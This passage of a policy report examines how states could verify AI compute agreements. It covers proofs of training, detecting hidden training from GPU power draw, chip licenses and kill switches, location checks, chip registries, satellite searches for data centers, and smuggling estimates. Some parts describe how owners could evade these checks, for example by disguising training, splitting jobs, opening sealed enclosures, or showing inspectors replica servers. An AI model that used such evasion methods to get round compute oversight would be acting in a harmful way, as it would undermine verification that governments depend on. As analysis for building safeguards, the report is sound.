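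The millionfold figure may be too low for real use, where a model's answer depends on a long conversation and the proof may have to cover all of it. The proof software could also contain bugs like those that have let people "prove" false statements in other applications. However, Cankaya has since called the second version of the working draft outdated, partly because such proofs could be practical sooner than it estimated.

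Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, apply the idea to training itself. The developer commits in advance to a secret specification of the run, hashes intermediate results during training, and then proves that selected steps followed the specification. A rule such as a compute cap could be a condition that each proof has to confirm. Peigné and colleagues estimate that training would slow by less than 10 percent, and that a usable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They list thirteen unsolved problems. Their design also covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and would need extending to cover models like DeepSeek-V3.

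Recomputation and proofs show that a declared program produced a given output, but inspectors also need to know that the program wasn't training a model. Reading the program may not help, because the owner wants to keep it secret and no general procedure can determine what every possible program does. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) suggests a property that inspectors could test without reading the program. A workload is compartmentalized if the owner can divide it into pieces that each have a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation, and that don't depend on anything left over from the other pieces.

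Inference divides up this way naturally. A conversation of a million tokens is a few megabytes of text, and a trillion-parameter model processes it in roughly 2 × 10^18 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations is 50 million times too big to fit into such a piece. Cutting the run into small steps would not make it fit, because each step needs the current state of the model as an input, and that state, at 14 terabytes, is millions of times larger than the conversation. Reuter and colleagues argue that no training method, even one designed for the purpose, could pass their test while carrying out a frontier run.

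If that argument is correct, it removes the main doubt about low-communication training, because it doesn't depend on how today's methods work. But it is a recent theoretical result about frontier runs, and a test that allows long conversations may also allow some post-training.

### Telling training from inference by outside observation

The least intrusive approach would be to infer what a data center is running from outside, using its electricity use, its heat or the pattern of its network traffic. Training differs from inference in that a training run repeats the same cycle for weeks, and the power drawn rises and falls with each cycle. But nobody has shown that an outsider can rely on such signs when the owner wants to hide them.

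*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a low feasibility rating to identifying training by the number of chips working together. A cloud company might use this number to spot a suspicious customer, but a state that controls the whole data center can divide a large job into many small ones. The paper gives a medium rating to monitoring traffic inside individual servers, but notes that training and inference both spread work across a server's chips, so this may not distinguish them either.

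A power meter on a whole data center measures the combined draw of everything running inside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this reading as one dominant training run on top of many smaller runs and fine-tuning jobs, and compares it with the reading when inference replaces the dominant run. The smaller jobs are legal, but their power draw has rhythms in the same range as the one inspectors are looking for, so the detector has to find one rhythm among several similar ones.

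Measurements on single chips look much better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier experimenters had fitted classifiers to labelled examples of training and inference. These reached 97 or 98 percent accuracy, but in the worst cases detection fell below 50 percent when someone disguised the training in a way the classifier hadn't seen. Kimpson recorded both permitted work and training, including disguised training, but fitted the detector to the permitted work alone and had it flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, after a median of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

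This is the best evidence so far that outside observation can work, but it still falls short of what a treaty would need. The model on the chip had 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than the trillion-parameter example. One false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 chips would add up to more than 11,000 an hour, although a single alarm is too little to estimate the rate from. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. In Kimpson's tests, leaving out one kind of permitted work usually caused a flood of alarms, which inspectors would notice. Mixing a small amount of training into the recording was worse, because the detector then missed hidden training and raised no alarm. Inspectors can partly guard against this by running known training to see whether the detector reacts, but that check didn't expose every failure. Kimpson also didn't test an owner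 who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

Even with better sensors, inspectors couldn't distinguish a chip that produces attempts at a task for reinforcement learning from one that serves customers. The work is part of training only because the results go to another chip that adjusts the model's weights. To rule out such training, inspectors need to know which model is running and where its outputs go, so at some point they have to sample the work itself.

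### What is ready at the end of 2026

Three long reports set out most of these methods and judge them differently. Mauricio Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification. One is security built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way because a cheater would have to get past every layer. If three layers each missed 30 percent of violations and failed independently, all three would miss the same violation less than 3 percent of the time. But a government that controls the building, the staff and the police might defeat several layers at once.

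In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification will be, but still find that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. Some of these agreements could be verified with existing hardware, and others only after heavy investment. They add that spending on verification now affects which agreements will be possible later. Scher and Thiergart rate each mechanism's feasibility and estimate its development time. They estimate less than a year for both mechanisms described above, the one for counting the chips in a job and the one for traffic within servers. A device that can be built that quickly may still fail to verify what it was built to verify.

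Estimates for the main methods vary, and some of them come from people who want to build the system in question.

| Method | Tested so far | Estimated time to be usable |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, tracing cables, switching off | Ordinary inspection techniques | Needs access more than development |
| Removing fast links, limiting bandwidth | Simple components; effect on frontier training unknown | Within a year (*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*) |
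| Recomputing sampled traffic | Separate parts, not a complete tap | Probably within a year, with leakage uncertain (same source) |
| Memory wipes | A Raspberry Pi and one H200 server | Perhaps impractical within a year (same source) |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | A design | About 36 months to a proof of concept (Peigné and colleagues) |
| Sensors on individual chips | One chip and a small model | No estimate |

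*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* at first called it an open question whether anyone could add effective checks to existing data centers at short notice. Its author later became more hopeful and expected prototypes of some methods within months. In one built-in method, a protected area of the chip certifies which model is running. *Beyond Training* rates this method as near-term, meaning that developers could comply with a legal requirement for it in two or three years. A national regulator may trust the chipmaker's certificate, but a rival government probably won't. The field is also small. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May meeting on these methods that brought together just over 100 researchers and engineers.

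As of December 2026, no tested system can let a large data center operate normally while assuring a hostile government that the center isn't training a forbidden model. Such a system could plausibly be ready in one to three years, or sooner if governments funded it and let their intelligence services try to break it. Until then, an agreement signed now would have to rely on cruder measures.

A shutdown is the most dependable option. States could declare their large clusters, let inspectors count the chips, and switch off whatever the inspectors couldn't yet verify. Inspectors would learn almost no secrets from machines that were off. Clusters that stayed in service could run in small groups of racks, without their fast networks. As trials showed that taps and other checks worked, states could return more of the chips to use.

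Such an arrangement would be expensive. If an H100 earns two dollars an hour, idling 100,000 of them would forgo about 1.75 billion dollars a year and also harm everyone who was using them. It would also delay a large training run less than it seems to. Inspectors would see at once if a state cut the seals and turned the power back on, but its 100,000 chips could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. For a longer delay, the state would have to dismantle the cluster or send the chips somewhere it couldn't quickly retrieve them.

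## Limits built into the chips

Dismantling a cluster delays a breakout but leaves its chips unusable in the meantime. A control built into the chips might also delay a breakout while letting them keep working. Such a control is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in a chip or its enclosure that reports, restricts or stops the chip's use. Reports let other states check compliance, restrictions slow a breakout, and a shutdown that a rival can trigger reduces what a defector could gain. Koopmanschap and Barten found kill switches in four of the eight treaty proposals they compared, expiring licenses in three, and limits on a chip's computing rate in two.

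### What a chip can report

The simplest thing to report is location. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has and sends back the result. The landmark checks the signature and the time the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 300,000 km/s

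A reply after 6 milliseconds means the chip is at most 900 kilometers away. If the landmark is in Singapore, more than 2,000 kilometers from the Chinese mainland, the chip isn't on the mainland. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away but can't make it look closer, unless somebody extracts the chip's key and puts it in a computer near the landmark.

Locating chips this way is imprecise because signals take detours and wait in queues. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually good enough for export controls, which mostly concern what country a chip is in. It is too coarse for a treaty, because a state could move 10,000 chips from a declared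 data center to a hidden one 15 miles away and still pass. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect much better precision when the landmark is very close to the chip, so inspectors could put one inside each declared site. Inspectors would still have to visit when a chip stopped replying, since it might be stolen, broken or switched off.

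A chip could also keep signed records of its work. In Petrie and colleagues' design, a processor beside each AI chip counts the operations behind every intermediate result and attaches a signed receipt when it passes the result on. Adding up the receipts all the way back to the random numbers that training started from gives the model's training compute. The owner can then prove that a run took fewer than 10^25 operations without revealing the exact figure.

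The same receipts can help show that a forbidden run did not happen, if they account for everything the chips could have done. Taps on a data center's cables can't provide that accounting. At peak, 100,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, so records missing 4 percent of that total could hide a run of 10^25 operations.

### Slower chips and smaller clusters

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described a "fixed set" design that lets each chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. The effect is like disconnecting a data center's fast network, but the owner can't undo it with new cables. If each group had 1,000 H100s, one group would need almost eight years for a training run of 10^26 operations that takes 100,000 H100s 29 days. The weak point is again training methods that rarely need chips to communicate,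 because they could spread one run over many groups.

Limiting a chip's computing rate avoids that problem but costs more. Halving the rate doubles breakout time, but it also halves the number of customers a chip can serve, because training and inference use the same arithmetic. A restriction that slowed only training would cost far less. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, selling graphics cards that ran games at full speed but slowed to about half speed when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash, which had far fewer resources than a state, published a program that restored full speed on most of the others.

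### Licenses that run out

Stopping a chip altogether is simpler because the chip doesn't have to recognize what it is computing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a method called offline licensing, which needs only new firmware, the basic software a chip loads when it starts.

A regulator issues a license for each chip. The license is a small file containing the chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work, and the regulator signs it with a private key. When the chip starts, it checks the signature and the identity, and it accepts the license only if the license number is higher than any it has used before. It stores the new number in memory that the owner can't rewrite, then works normally while a meter counts down the allowed cycles. At zero, the chip stops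 until it gets another license. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's speed.

The numbering prevents an owner from using a license twice, and the identity check prevents an owner from using one license on many chips. A separate counter blocks older firmware that lacks the license check. An owner could still save up licenses, so before issuing more, the regulator would ask for signed proof that the chip had used the old ones. The chips need no internet connection because someone can carry the files in by hand. This may matter to a government that runs secret clusters.

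This adds more to a stopping point when licenses are short. Suppose a state breaks the agreement on the day its 100,000 H100s receive new licenses. If the licenses last a week, the chips, running at 40 percent of peak, would complete 2.4 × 10^25 operations before they stop, about a quarter of a 10^26 run. With three-month licenses, they would finish the run with two months to spare. A million chips would finish it in three days, so even weekly licenses would not prevent it.

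Hardware limits how short a license can be. The most secure memory for recording used licenses may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, and every license uses up at least one. If a chip has 100 bits and a five-year life, each license has to last 18 days. In Petrie's alternative, the chip sends the regulator a fresh request containing random data, which the regulator signs and returns. Licenses can then be as short as the parties like, but the owner needs constant contact with the regulator.

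### Rules that the parties can update

A license check can only switch a chip on or off. Petrie and colleagues' flexible guarantees would let states enforce more detailed rules and change them later. Each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, much simpler computer called the guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through this processor, which can monitor what the chip is doing, sign statements about it and encrypt the results. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, so the chip can no longer be used to prove anything. The circuit could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

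Owners could use the processor only to prove claims to others, or it could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run at an agreed number of operations. A change to the rules would take effect only if a specified group of states had signed it. Chips would have to install an update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, or stop working.

This would make it easier to lower a compute cap as training methods improve. Once the states had agreed on a new figure, they could apply it to every chip without sending inspectors to reconfigure each data center. But if updates are compulsory, any state whose signature they require can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Chips with expired rules could instead fall back on a simple baseline, such as working only in small clusters.

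Petrie and colleagues point out that even complete monitoring by a processor can't reveal whether someone looking for software flaws wants to repair or exploit them. Chips are therefore much better suited to enforcing a cap on operations than a ban on military use.

### A halt that either side can trigger

Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China, would use such controls to make defection less rewarding. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defense of the plan, explains that AI chips would be kept in registered, inspected data centers and would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either country stop the chips at any time. Because this technology might not be ready in time, the plan would use cruder kill switches until it is.

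Requiring chips to have a license signed by both countries works better than relying on a shutdown message, which a defector can easily block by unplugging the cable. Either country could then stop the chips by withholding its signature. If licenses lasted one day, 100,000 H100s could complete at most 3.5 × 10^24 operations after the other side refused to renew, well short of a 10^26-operation run. Petrie already suggests requiring several regulators to sign, as protection against a stolen key.

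Petrie and colleagues' estimates of when an agreement would be stable help show why this matters. They think it would hold if a defector had at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, if racing carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and if winning were less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. Counting a loss or a catastrophe as zero, and staying in the agreement as one, defection at those limits is worth

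0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1

which is no better than staying. If a halt cut the chance of winning to 40 percent, winning would have to be almost 2.8 times as good before defection paid. The inputs are guesses, and a government might rate victory much higher than that. A halt also does nothing about chips that were never under the agreement.

The risks of a halt mechanism depend on whose chips it stops. If each country could halt only the other's chips, both would be tempted to do it first in a crisis, when the chips might be running hospitals, banks and air defenses. If a halt stopped both countries' chips, neither could gain much by surprise. This arrangement seems safer, but it makes the threat of a halt less believable, because a government might hesitate to stop its own chips even in response to a real breach.

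### Seals against an owner with a laboratory

Everything so far assumes that the owner can't remove the controls, even though the owner keeps the chips in its own buildings. Petrie accepts that a firmware-only license is open to physical attack, such as tampering with the wires to the meter. He is somewhat reassured by the cost of the equipment and the difficulty of repeating delicate work on thousands of chips.

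Sealed enclosures offer reasonable protection against smugglers but weaker protection against a major power. A state with 100,000 chips could ruin a thousand of them while learning how to open the rest. After that, the seals would mainly delay it. If opening one enclosure took a technician ten hours, 100 technicians working ten hours a day would need 1,000 days to open all 100,000. At one hour each, they would need 100 days. Either delay would add a lot to the 29 days the training run itself takes, but a state might find a software flaw that unlocked every chip at once.

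Most proposals for chip controls come from the debate on export controls, which can work despite some failures. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests firmware that disables a chip when it enters an unauthorized area, and presents this as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips rather than as perfect security. The policy would succeed even if a tenth of smuggled chips still worked. A treaty would need more reliable controls, because a rival with a million chips could complete the 29-day run if a tenth of them escaped the controls.

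Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they expect that strong physical protection could take several years to develop and that early versions would need occasional inspections. Inspectors can't watch every operation, so the chips would still need seals, but the seals would only have to survive until the next visit.

### Whether both sides could trust the design

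A function that lets a rival locate or stop a country's chips looks like sabotage to a government that hasn't agreed to it. In May 2025, US senators introduced a bill to require location checks in exported AI chips. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking and American experts' claims that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either function.

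Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors through which anyone could remotely access or control them. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that Nvidia shouldn't build any. In his view a kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers will eventually find. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found weaknesses. In August Chinese officials still urged companies to avoid the H20.

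Reber's argument is strongest against secret functions controlled by one government, whereas an agreement would use a published design and both sides would hold keys. Expiring licenses are also safer than an ordinary kill switch in one respect, because someone who stole a signing key could use it to keep chips running but not to turn them off. The objection still applies, however, because any added function gives attackers a new target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises this concern even about simple location checks.

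Petrie and colleagues would have both sides publish the source code, question every design choice, and take sample chips apart to compare them with the drawings. They would also put the factories that make the key components under international supervision. Even these measures wouldn't entirely rule out hidden sabotage of the silicon.

An Nvidia chip accepts any recent enough firmware signed by Nvidia, and Nvidia is subject to American law. If the United States wanted to leave the agreement, it could order the company to issue firmware without the license check. China could do the same with Huawei, which designs Chinese AI chips. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require both countries' signatures on firmware as well as on licenses, and neither company has an obvious reason to accept that.

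### Chips already in use

New designs don't cover the chips already in data centers, which would need controls added afterward. Petrie thinks a firmware update could add them to the H100. Nvidia's documentation describes firmware signature checks and protection against returning to an older version, which together imply that the chip has most of what offline licensing needs. It is less clear how much secure memory is free. A regulator could make the update compulsory, or tie it to warranties and permission to buy more chips. Each chip would then send a signed report confirming that it could no longer load the old version.

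Where firmware isn't enough, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding hardware to existing machines or repurposing the card that connects a server to the network. Such a card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, inside a cabinet with locks, seals and cameras. This is less secure than a sealed chip but doesn't require waiting for a new generation of chips. Some older chips have no built-in security to update, and smuggled chips won't receive the update.

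### From the first assessments to the Chip Security Act

Two American assessments put these mechanisms on the policy agenda in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that leading chips already had many of the necessary features, but these needed strengthening against well-funded attackers. CNAS expected more robust hardware to take two to four years. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, covered offline licensing as well as the fixed set. Kulp and colleagues were most worried about cheap attacks that an owner could repeat on thousands of chips. A few months later, Petrie estimated that a firmware version could be in use within a year.

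Almost three years on, governments and companies are still working on the most modest function, locating a chip. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that such a system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give inspectors useful leads. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

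Nvidia has its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, but it gave no date for the requirement. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that it combines data from servers with signal delays. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count.

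The Chip Security Act, the bill that alarmed Beijing, is still before Congress. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The draft is less demanding than either side's language suggests, since exporters could use facility inspections or company attestations instead of signals from the chip.

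The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the act in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to attach it to the annual defense bill, which presidents rarely veto. The act was still under consideration on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate of AI safety rules who put the chance of Congress passing at least a couple of the pending chip measures at up to 65 percent.

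The act could later cover some of the functions a treaty would need. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, the Commerce Department would have a year to study tamper prevention and workload verification, and could require them within the following two years. If the act became law this winter, exported American chips might need these protections by about the end of 2029. But only the US government would receive the results of the checks, which wouldn't apply to chips that the United States keeps or that China makes for itself.

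## Finding chips that were never declared

Licenses, location checks and inspections work only on chips that the parties know about, so an agreement also depends on an accurate count of the world's AI chips. Small errors in the count matter because the total is large, at 20.2 million H100-equivalents in a 2026 tally. If 1 percent were missing from the count, someone could have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as it would take to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

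States would have to track new chips as they leave the factory and also find the ones already in use, which is much harder.

### From the factory to the data center

A chip registry would resemble the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep for uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording its life from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could then calculate

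chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips destroyed

This works only if they know how many chips were made. For now they could find out, because so few companies are involved. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it at scale.

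Inspectors at these plants could check one company's figures against another's. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a packaging plant that made a million H100s but declared only 900,000 would have to explain what happened to 500,000 stacks.

Koopmanschap and Barten would also have the parties halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track, and normally withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from anyone outside the agreement. If tracking failed altogether, the parties could stop making new AI chips, which would require closing only a handful of plants.

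Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some customers buy from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell, and others from small resellers around the world. Following every chip through this network on paper isn't feasible. Avellar and Grunewald rate shipping documents as the least effective way to verify a chip's location, because people can forge them and companies can hide their ownership. They give high ratings to site visits, signal-delay checks and short-notice demands that an owner send back particular chips.

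Inspectors can be misled even when they visit a site. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left the country. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment runs. Inspectors also need a record of which chips belong at a site to tell whether any are missing.

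The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has outdated technology and too little money for this work. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore give much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors. That may be good enough for US export controls, but China would have little reason to trust auditors accredited by the US government.

### How long the supply chain will stay concentrated

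The supply chain is less useful to inspectors in China, where SMIC makes processors for Huawei without ASML's most advanced machines. For now, though, China makes few AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to still be three to four years behind Nvidia's.

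The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a similar estimate by the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or 1 to 2 percent of American production. A B300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so Huawei would be making roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents in a year. That is a tiny share of the world's supply but enough for a large training cluster.

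An agreement signed in the next few years would need inspectors in Chinese factories, and China would presumably want the same access to American ones. After about 2030, a registry that covered only TSMC and the three memory makers would miss a growing part of the supply.

There is a good case for starting the registry before any agreement. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this continues, the total stock will grow at about the same rate, and chips sold in the previous two years will always make up about 84 percent of it:

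1 − 1/2.5² = 0.84

A chip registry that had been running for two years when an agreement took effect would cover most of the world's computing capacity. Inspectors would still have to search for the remaining 16 percent, which would be in chips older than the registry.

### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under its controls. Under this principle, states must prevent the misuse of monitored chips, keep new chips out of unmonitored hands, and find existing chips that nobody declared. Better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a dangerous model, so for each task they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the size of computing facility below which the available measures stop working.

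Koopmanschap and Barten find no such point for monitored chips. Inspectors watch each chip separately, so lowering the limit doesn't make any chip harder to watch, and they can always cut the power to the building. Enforcement gets more expensive, though, because more people have enough chips to break a lower limit. The finding covers only specialized AI chips, since the analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards.

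Tracking new chips has no clear point at which it stops working either, although stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier as fewer are needed. Controls on factories are more vulnerable. Nobody can build a secret plant for frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex. If older and simpler chips became good enough for a dangerous model, a secret plant would be more realistic, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be easier to find than the data center that used its chips.

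Finding undeclared chips is the first task to fail. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for facilities that nobody has tried to hide. The ranges for the number of data centers come from earlier research and are rough, especially in the middle row, where Koopmanschap and Barten had to place the number between two other estimates.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power | Detectability |
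|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | About 1,325 to 30,000 | Much harder |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | No distinguishing feature |

Analysts using satellite images find data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but gives off as much heat as a far larger building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is suspicious. It isn't proof, because the country has nearly six million commercial buildings and more than 150,000 of the smaller ones have cooling towers,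 though most of those are probably modest rooftop units.

Electricity use is another clue. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's use is nearly constant. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use power steadily too, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Monitors also need the utility's records, which a hostile government can withhold. Such a government can also close its airspace to surveillance aircraft, though not to satellites.

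The evidence that detection breaks down around 10,000 H100-equivalents is thin. It comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The study provides little evidence about facilities between 3 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public research.

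Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, but nobody outside those agencies can estimate well by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers couldn't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. This is a serious gap compared with MIRI's proposed limits, because 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak would reach 10^24 operations in about three days.

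The eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding undeclared ones. Because progress on detection may be harder, Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should put most of their effort there. Their analysis is purely technical and doesn't cover legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what happens after someone finds a violation.

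### Tracing chips through records and people

Documents can reveal chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the untraced chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster.

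That bound is very approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as chips, but Epoch AI measures the stock in H100-equivalents, and one new chip can count as two or more. In April 2026 Epoch AI also found that it had overstated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its figure for "Other" owners. That error was as large as the number Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

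Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only about 15 percent of the total, or three million H100-equivalents. It was not meant to be a full census, but its entries can be quite detailed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, uses satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that a site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 237 megawatts, though which part of Google uses them is a guess. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing capacity. This search was in the United States, where permits and company filings are public. A similar search in China would have less information to work with.

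Trade statistics can help reveal undeclared chips because two governments record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. But countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and the gap doesn't show who has the chips if they were smuggled.

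People may be the best source of information about small facilities. Scher and colleagues point out that a data center involves researchers, operators, hardware sellers and air-conditioning technicians. They propose protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff to spot-check each government's reports, and using intelligence services to look for purchases outside official channels.

Judging by the nuclear record, human sources can expose secret programs, but at unpredictable times. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before it was operating. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, exposed Israel's weapons program in 1986, about two decades after Israel is thought to have built its first bomb. Human sources are also less useful for finding facilities too small for satellites to identify, because those facilities employ fewer people who could talk.

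### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls provide the best evidence so far on how well anyone can keep track of AI chips. The United States has barred sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

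Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legal channels, about half of them in the Super Micro case. Another large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000.

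The second estimate starts with the market inside China, where reporters had found dozens of sellers. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the volume each handled and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave 700,000. The two figures roughly agree, which is encouraging, though both rely on some of the same cases and press reports.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, a 10 percent detection rate would imply 1.5 million smuggled chips, and an 80 percent rate about 190,000. Two earlier estimates, from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, were somewhat lower,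 but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's.

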